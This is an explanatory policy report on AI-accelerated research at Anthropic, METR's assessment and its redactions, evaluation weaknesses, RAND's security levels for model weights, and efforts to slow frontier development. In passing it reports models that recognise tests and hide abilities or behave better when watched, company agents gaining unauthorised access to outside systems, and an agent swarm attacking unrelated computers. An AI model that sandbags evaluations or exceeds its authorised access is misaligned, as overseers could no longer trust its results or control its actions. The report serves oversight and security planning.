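1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one unit, doubling the total to four requires algorithms to contribute three. Algorithmic progress must therefore be about three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
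2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, progress rises with the square root of the work done. Making it two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the necessary increase might be about tenfold.

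Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calls this very uncertain. The second step is especially sensitive to the weight given to researchers' work. If that weight were two-thirds instead of one-half, tripling algorithmic progress would take about 5 times as much work, and if it were one-third, 27 times as much. Still, the calculation shows why employees can feel that their company has been transformed while its models improve only twice as fast.

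*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for planners, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Judging evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of METR's strongest evidence. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. METR used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not have settled the argument.

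Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made the study harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them because rivals could use the missing material to speed up. This is a serious reason if one believes the study's conclusion, because publishing ways to speed up would leave everyone less time to act, but it is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the study at all, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

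The public figures alone make it likely that Anthropic is going faster than before, but with estimates running from 1.1 to 2.9, they cannot establish that it is going twice as fast. Readers have to trust the judgement of METR's team for that stronger claim, and the team was not unanimous. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

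In the four-company exercise earlier in the year, by contrast, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Publishing findings on whether agents could go rogue apparently requires disclosing fewer trade secrets than publishing findings on how quickly a company is improving its training methods. A planner who wants evidence for the public should therefore expect more from studies of rogue agents. Evidence about the pace of improvement may have to go to someone who can read it in confidence, such as a government agency with the power to demand it.

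### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about its own acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can reach it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace, if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. The company must also think that the trend, if it continues, will probably produce further acceleration.

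Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using the private report's data, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

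METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra concluded from METR's November study and the policy that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

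Reviews of this kind have become more thorough. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about research risks, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that the February report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR had received some of this evidence through other work with the company, and did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. By November, METR could compare the public and private versions of a report and describe how they differed.

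Anthropic then changed its position within about two weeks, in documents for its planned stock market listing:

- On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

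The day before that last filing, Anthropic had published a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's general direction.

Letting expectations count is useful because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always act late. METR's verdict on the July models came 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic really was progressing twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in more than seven months. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and it redacted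 its forecasts from METR's study.

A sharp threshold is also hard to apply when the measurement is imprecise. METR's benchmark interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a policy that required action as soon as the top of the interval reached 2 would already have taken effect, but one that required the whole interval to be above 2 would not. The better rule depends on what the company would have to do. Extra monitoring does little harm if the alarm is false, so it should need little evidence. A company would reasonably want stronger evidence before a long halt, although it should not wait for certainty if the damage could be irreversible.

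Anthropic's planned responses are mostly of the less demanding kind. It intends to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models are aligned, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. These measures would give people a better chance of noticing trouble, but none of them limits how fast the company develops AI. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

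### How tests fail when time is short

When models improve quickly, they soon score near the maximum on existing tests. A test saturated in this way can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. In November 2025 the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by wunan on LessWrong, observed that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. He thought the company had offered very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic speed-up. A year later METR still found Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated.

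Harder tests are expensive, mainly because people have to attempt them too. If three skilled people each attempt 50 tasks that take 100 hours apiece, the testing takes 15,000 hours, or seven and a half working years. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models will catch up with tasks eight times longer than they can manage today in less than 11 months. Comparing models with people is also becoming less useful. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. When a model does better than people, their results no longer show how far ahead it is.

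Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and then behave better than they would in ordinary use or hide abilities that would lead their developers to restrict them. METR raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary by PulseAugur. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of its real work inside the company. None of these methods is conclusive, and the last requires access that only an inside team has. A clean result on a behavioural test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a bad result is of danger.

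Outside testing often begins too late to affect when staff start using a model, which is the decision that matters for the danger from automated research. Testing that starts ten working days before release may leave enough time to warn the public, but by then the model may have been used for weeks to help build its successor. A company could give assessors access on the same day as its employees. The main drawbacks would be the staff time required and more people knowing the company's secrets.

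METR notes in its guide to time horizons that most jobs also involve dealing with other people, which checkable tasks leave out. This also affects the Anthropic study, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and METR is unsure how far it extends to broader real-world abilities. An assessor can partly make up for this by asking what has changed in the company's daily work, such as which decisions staff now leave to AI and how often they have to reverse them.

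### Making a result count

A test reduces risk only if somebody acts differently because of it. Suppose an assessment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real danger, a 70 per cent chance of then reaching the right people in time, and a 30 per cent chance of making them act. It then has about a 17 per cent chance of helping. Perfect detection would raise this to 21 per cent, while doubling the chance of action would raise it to 34 per cent. Many existing rules are weakest at getting people to act on the results.

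| Measure | What it requires | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The company assesses itself and reports, with outside review | The company carries out its own plans |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | The model has no set standard to meet |
| SB 813 (California) | Nothing, as audits are voluntary | Having had an audit may count in a later lawsuit |
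| AB 1405 (California, from 2029) | Auditors register and meet standards | Developers need not have an audit at all |
| Microsoft's proposal | Governments test the most advanced models before release | Safeguards, then limits on development or use |

Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes the Californian laws and concludes that only SB 53 has had much effect so far. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal if employees are the first to notice a problem. But most of what the public learns under the law comes from documents the developers write themselves, and the August risk report shows that a company's public account can be more reassuring than its private one.

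The other two laws prepare for audits without requiring any. SB 813 creates a class of auditors with government credentials, and the state must set the criteria for them by 1 May 2027. AB 1405's register starts in 2029. The combined forecast used earlier gives a 52 per cent chance that AI research will be automated before then, so the register would more likely than not start after the decisions it might have informed.

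In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to implement the audit laws faster. It also told them to recommend, by 16 November, what to do about mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, off-switches and wider incident reporting. Californian bills usually take effect the following January, so any measure that must work within 6 to 12 months needs a two-thirds urgency vote, a place in the budget, another executive order or emergency powers. Moses expects the federal government to oppose any binding safety standard, because a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

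The federal testing scheme that President Trump set up in June is voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR's study shows how much control a company can keep under such a pledge. Anthropic cooperated more fully than METR had expected, but it still decided which requests to grant, dropped one line of inquiry and controlled what readers saw. A less willing company could reveal almost nothing without breaking the pledge.

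Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that the law require governments to test the models that define the frontier before anyone releases them. Independent assessors would also examine companies, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Legislatures would decide in advance what officials may do with the results. Officials would begin by demanding more information, tests and safeguards, and could go as far as restricting a developer's computing power or placing the technology under stronger public control.

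Deciding this in advance is the proposal's most valuable feature, because officials who find a danger could act within days instead of waiting for a new law. However, testing before release misses models that a company uses for its own research but never releases. Microsoft partly fills this gap with separate limits on AI that does research autonomously, which would become stricter as the AI becomes more capable and independent. How regulators would measure that independence is still an open problem. METR needed 11 weeks and an unusually cooperative company to produce an estimate for one developer, and the estimate had a wide margin of error.

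A government would also need staff who could do such work. Microsoft suggests building on the methods that companies and independent evaluators already use, while officials keep control of requirements and important decisions. This would save years, but it would also give the industry a large say in how governments test it, and Microsoft, as an AI developer, has an interest in the result. A legislature could reduce that influence by letting the agency hire its own evaluators and choose its own tests.

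A usable trigger has to specify a measurement, a person who decides, a deadline and an action. It should also state what happens if the evidence is unclear, because it usually will be. For example, a company could agree that if an outside team's best estimate of acceleration passes 2, it will give that team daily access within two weeks. It could also agree that if it withholds the data, everyone will proceed as if the estimate had passed 2. Without that second agreement, the company could postpone the trigger by being slow to hand over evidence.

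### Whether testing lends approval to a race

Some people who want AI development to slow down see all this as a distraction, or worse. They argue that each test a model passes gives its developer something to show regulators and customers. The next model will probably pass too, and the one after that may as well, while each helps to build a more dangerous successor. Raemon, a commenter on Moses's post, makes a similar argument, saying that he is not very interested in safety requirements because the next few AIs won't be unsafe, and that what matters is slowing down training. Raemon thinks requirements might help by delaying training, but expects the delay to be small.

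METR's review of the July models lends the objection some support. The finding that their catastrophic risk was low may well have been right, but the same company was then heading towards the threshold it announced in November. Looking only at the current model's safety would have missed that progress. Evaluators also have reasons to be polite, since a company can refuse to invite them back. METR wrote the first draft of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

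The reply is that assessments can alarm people as well as reassure them, and often did in 2026. METR's study of Anthropic led several forecasters to expect automated research sooner, and Cotra called the study the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Advocates of a slowdown now cite it as evidence, and would need similar measurements to carry one out.

This answers the objection better for studies of a company's direction than for pass-or-fail tests before a release. An evaluator that runs pass-or-fail tests can still avoid merely giving the company its approval by stating how long the result is likely to hold and reporting the trend alongside it. Funders can help by making their support conditional on the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions without the company's consent and to name any question the company refused to let it investigate.

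## Protecting model weights and research secrets

If an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, its developer can restrict it, retrain it or delay its release. None of these steps affects a stolen copy, so a planner who funds evaluations also has a reason to care about theft.

### What thieves can take

Model weights are the most obvious target because they contain the results of all the money spent on chips, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs little more than computers to run them.

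A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which helps defenders because a large transfer is easier to notice or block than a small one. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave the system, copying them out would take 23 days. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits on transfer speed would be extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others expected them to fail and cause severe disruption.

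A limit on outgoing data does not protect research secrets. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in a conference talk, *Security*, that a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. A researcher can give that away in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists 44 ways for secrets to get out. The experts consulted for the report thought that routes through people, such as a careless remark at a conference, were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

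Research secrets can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that steals eight months' worth of methods can get the same result with half the computing power.

An intruder can also use a model on the company's computers without copying it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's document, describes a case from April. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several of its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Nobody reached the weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation.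 Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as companies close off these easier routes.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each class. A company at a given level can probably stop attackers in the corresponding class and has also taken the measures for all lower levels. The team sizes and budgets in the table come from the *Security Forecast* that accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario.

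| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and criminals who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, full encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few central copies, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme |
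| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 people and up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so an intruder who controls the rest of the computer still can't read them.

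RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers fail independently and an attacker has an even chance of getting through each one, the attacker gets through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four 6 per cent of the time and eight 0.4 per cent of the time. In practice, a bribed employee might get past several layers at once. A thief also needs only one way in, so extra strength in one place doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as an unguarded second copy of the weights.

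The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also argued that a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and no company has tested a complete SL5 system against a real attack.

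RAND thought a company could carry out most of the report's urgent recommendations within about a year if it made them a priority. These include central storage for the weights, fewer people with access and an insider-threat programme, so they cover much of SL3. RAND did not estimate how long each level would take, but it thought defences against the most capable states might take five years, or until 2029 if work began in 2024. It considered SL5 impossible at the time of writing and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

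### The levels companies have reached

No public audit shows which level each company has reached, so outsiders have to rely on estimates and company disclosures. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with a few possibly starting on SL4 and some far behind. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis from 2026, frontier companies are now broadly at SL3.

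Even that may be generous. Anthropic's August report covers protection against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can stop them. RAND's SL3, by contrast, covers insiders. Anthropic also lists ten controls on its weights, such as limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. But it redacted its caveats about six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

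Companies also have weaker security than some of their own documents recommend. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Hobbhahn also wanted companies to reach SL4 before AI could replace a top researcher.

Better AI may push them further behind. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, said in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that AI able to break into an entire business network without a skilled operator might become widely available within a year. Defenders will have better tools too, but Nevo expects attackers to benefit first. A criminal gang could then do what once took a much larger team, and a company that kept its SL3 defences unchanged would no longer be safe from criminals.

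In 2026, AI companies' own agents also gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems, including in incidents that Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Companies therefore have to protect their weights and computers from the AI they run as well as from people.

### What can be ready in three months, a year or longer

A company can sort security work by lead time. RAND's one-year figure covers its urgent recommendations as a group, so the first row below is an estimate. That row lists work that needs decisions and changes to settings but little construction.

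| Lead time | Weights | Research secrets | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three months | Find every copy, remove unnecessary access, require two people to approve transfers, write a plan for a theft | Strengthen logins, train staff, limit who can read the most valuable documents | The company |
| About a year | Move the weights to a few central systems, build copy-resistant interfaces, hire expert attackers to test them | Classify information formally, divide up networks, watch for insider threats | The company and its suppliers |
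| Several years | Build isolated data centres and chips designed to protect weights | Build shielded offices, vet staff to government standards, divide knowledge between teams | Companies, chip makers and government |

A plan for responding to the theft of model weights is easy to neglect because it does nothing to prevent one. It should specify who tells the government, who can shut systems down and what the company will do if the thief publishes the weights. Speed also matters. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

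Confidential computing is harder than the other measures on RAND's urgent list. RAND thought it feasible in the near term, but in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) still found gaps in commercial chips, whose makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. A company with a year to prepare can adopt existing confidential computing but can't redesign the chips to close those gaps.

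Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on this slowest work. Their task force, which includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for any company to switch to SL5 within six months. One of the main purposes is to protect a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They argue that work must start early on buildings, chips and staff vetting, which companies can't add quickly. For example, a chip maker needs years to develop a security feature, and customers can influence the design only early on.

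The combined forecast used earlier gives a 52 per cent chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. If SL5 first becomes available then, it will more likely than not come too late, and switching to it could take up to another six months. The work is still useful in the slower scenarios, which make up the other 48 per cent.

SL5 would also restrict how a company works. In the draft standard, the weights sit inside an enclosure within a single building, and staff must carry any transfer above the data limit on encrypted drives. Companies that now train one model across several sites might have to stop doing so. Thiergart also points to staffing problems, noting that many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, that government clearances take too long for the industry, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

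Companies probably won't pay for all this themselves. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft, and that spending heavily on security puts it behind competitors that don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledges that the company thought it would probably need help with some safeguards for very capable models, and had hoped governments would be ready to provide it in time.

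Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national effort led by the White House. Full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but Nevo would begin with small prototypes that run models without doing the main training. The prototypes could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered only after training that it needed far stronger protection. Another proposal, which requires no construction, is for government hackers to attack important AI systems every three months, using methods that commercial testers can't copy. Companies would have to fix the serious weaknesses the hackers found. An official who expects automated research in 2027 should start with the attacks and the prototypes, since the large data centres won't be finished by then.

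### How experts ranked the work

In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks projects across the whole field. They interviewed senior people in AI governance, cybersecurity and AI development to find candidate projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the most promising ones at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be.

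The scores give two lists, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness. Importance is the average rating the experts gave. Cost-effectiveness compares importance with the effort required, including money and organisational difficulty, and with how much others are already doing.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage | A shared collection of security tools and guidance |
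| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for the most demanding security tests |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI might attack the systems it runs on |

Each full list has ten entries, and only information sharing and risk management for agents appear on both. Many of the most important projects need government action or years of engineering, while the cheapest mostly give the field common tools. A small funder could reasonably start with the cheapest projects. But the scores don't account for deadlines, and a planner who expects automated research soon should adjust for them. For example, a collection of guidance may help thousands of ordinary businesses without delaying a theft from a frontier company,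 while better security tests and incident plans would help frontier companies directly.

Deterrence, the top entry on the importance list, is attractive for short timelines because it needs no new technology. The government would decide in advance how to respond to a theft of weights, for instance with sanctions, and announce enough of its plan to make other states hesitate. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to prove publicly who was responsible for a theft. A state might also accept sanctions if it believed that the stolen model would decide which country became most powerful, so deterrence may be least effective for the models that most need protection.

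The ranking comes from a small group with interests in the outcome. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers, and two of them founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop, and the company could profit from several recommendations, including the specifications for security tests, which ranked second. The paper discloses all this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Nevo is also a senior author, so the agenda is not fully independent of RAND's earlier work. The scores are still a useful summary of what practitioners think, but small differences in rank mean little.

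### How much time security buys

Suppose a leading developer wants to stop making its AI more capable for a while and work on safety. It can do so until a rival catches up, either through its own research or by stealing the leader's model:

time for safety = the shorter of the lead and the time until theft

If a developer has an eight-month lead over a rival and a theft lets the rival catch up after three months, the lead lasts only three months. If better security delays the theft to twelve months, the lead lasts the full eight. Delaying the theft to two years adds nothing, because the rival catches up after eight months anyway. The extra security would become useful again if the lead were longer, which is one reason a long slowdown depends on security.

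Nobody knows when a theft will happen. Suppose a developer has an eight-month lead and there is a 50 per cent chance that its model is stolen after three months. Its expected lead is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8, or 5.5 months. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 25 per cent, the expected lead rises to 6.75 months. For a company that could lose its model at any time, each further reduction in the chance of theft lengthens the expected lead, until that chance reaches zero.

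A developer's lead shrinks when rivals steal its research methods. If a rival learns enough to catch up in five months instead of eight, the developer has only a five-month lead, even if its weights are perfectly protected. A company that protects only its weights can therefore lose much of the benefit through conversations and shared documents.

The formula assumes that the thief can use the model. A criminal gang with few chips could run some copies and do harm, but the theft wouldn't create a new competitor at the frontier unless the gang sold or published the weights. A state with large data centres could compete at once. A planner therefore needs to estimate who is likely to steal the model as well as when.

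### If protection against states comes too late

Todd includes security among his priorities because it can reduce the number of attackers able to steal a model and make the theft take longer, though he thinks companies probably can't keep out a determined state at this point. These benefits are a reason to spend money on security even for someone who expects automated research in 2027 and doubts that anything built by then will reliably stop the most capable states.

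A calculation supports the first of these benefits. Suppose ten criminal groups each have a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model during the eight-month lead, and one state has a 50 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody steals it. Stopping all the criminals raises this to 50 per cent. Halving the state's chance without stopping any of the criminals raises it only to 45 per cent, and would probably be much harder.

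The result depends on how capable the state is. If the state had a 95 per cent chance of stealing the weights, stopping the criminals would raise the chance of no theft only from 3 to 5 per cent. Even then, it matters who has the model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* recommends SL3 for current models because criminals might publish stolen weights, where anyone could use them. A state would have good reason to keep the weights to itself.

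The same essay argues that a careful company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would then put it under pressure to hurry. This is a good argument against taking on the full burden of SL5 early, but a weaker one against preparing for it. The task force's approach of building the option first postpones much of that burden until the company needs the protection.

### If open models catch up anyway

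Another objection is that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, follow the leaders within months. The commentator on Anthropic's August report considers the open model GLM 5.3 as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only by invitation. If open models catch up in four months, the formula gives the leader at most four months, however good its security is. Securing a model does little good once open models have matched it, so companies could reasonably concentrate on securing their newest models.

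The objection becomes less persuasive as AI speeds up research. If a leader is progressing twice as fast as before and open models stay four months behind, a thief gains the equivalent of eight months of progress at the old pace. The leader's most capable models may also be unreleased.

Thiergart adds that security would matter even if China had caught up. When two countries are close to automating AI research, each has a strong incentive to sabotage the other, and a delay of weeks might decide which one leads. This argument is aimed at people who want the United States to stay ahead, and someone who mainly wants slower AI development might not mind a damaged data centre. But tampering can also corrupt a model's training data or give the model hidden instructions. Its developer can then no longer trust it, which is dangerous whichever country is leading.

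### Secrecy and the power of the leader

Strong security can also prevent outsiders from scrutinizing a company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection for research secrets to restrict researchers' travel and communication. Secrecy has already limited outside scrutiny, for example through Anthropic's redactions in METR's study.

Security limits outside scrutiny mainly when it protects methods. Evaluators can test a model thoroughly through an interface that never reveals the weights, so a company can protect its weights strictly while excluding very few evaluators. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second of their five levels for its secrets. That choice would allow more outside scrutiny, but rivals would catch up sooner if the methods leaked.

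Hastings-Woodhouse considers a harder case, in which the US government runs a single secret AGI project. The proposed safeguards include internal auditors, legal protection for whistleblowers and a board with the power to block the training of a new model. Staff could also dispute decisions anonymously through a representative. A private company could adopt most of these safeguards, although auditors who depend on the project for their jobs are a poor substitute for independent ones. A company could also admit a few outside evaluators under the same security rules as its staff, as long as they remained free to publish their overall conclusions.

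The worry that security strengthens the leader is harder to answer, because security is partly meant to lengthen the lead. The formula gives the time a developer could spend on safety, but the developer could instead use that time to build a more powerful model, gaining an advantage without reducing the danger. Thiergart suggests that governments offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach SL4 or SL5. A government offering these incentives could also require the company to admit outside evaluators and to say in advance what it would do with a longer lead.

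## Slowing development through company agreements and state law

A longer lead makes AI safer only if the developer uses it for safety work, and a developer is more likely to do that when its rivals are slowing down too. A treaty could get them to slow down together, but treaties usually take years, and Jurkovic wants results within 6 to 12 months. In 2026, many writers who thought AI research would soon be automated turned instead to promises by the leading companies and to laws in California, where most of those companies have their headquarters.

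Slowing development this way is feasible because few companies work at the frontier. One Californian bill targets the five fastest-moving developers, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The heads of five companies can negotiate directly with one another, and one legislature can regulate most of those companies. But neither a company agreement nor a state law would do much to restrain developers in China, new companies that have made no commitments, or people who run open-weight models, so the slowdown gains time only until one of them catches up.

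### From the employees' statement to the September plan

The campaign became prominent in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed. The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing. They did not ask any company to slow down. They argued that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier together.

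Because the request was limited, people could sign it without agreeing on when to slow down, or whether to do so at all. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Signing did not commit them to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment urging companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only if it were international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

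In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

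Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm that it was safe.

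### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models can look like one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

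An earlier essay in Lawfare argues that companies avoid cooperating on safety partly because they are unsure what the law allows. It quotes one leading company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Even if every company said this, each could still wait for another to go first. They could solve this by agreeing on a date to slow down or pause, but their lawyers would worry most about that kind of discussion.

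A formal antitrust exemption would let companies discuss slowing down, but they might also use it to discuss prices or ways to keep newcomers out. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators can issue guidance without Congress, though it wouldn't stop private customers from suing. A compulsory limit on the speed of development avoids much of the problem, because companies don't need an agreement with their rivals to obey a law. This is one reason to work on state law even if the companies are willing to slow down.

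### Limits measured by perplexity

Any shared limit needs a measure that allows comparison across companies. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to measure how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using Pachocki's measure to set these limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026).

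To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text in small pieces, called tokens, and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

This is the pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, and a lower figure is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage that Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes. A limit could work like this:

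1. Developers agree on a sample of text that none of them trains on, and on a first limit.
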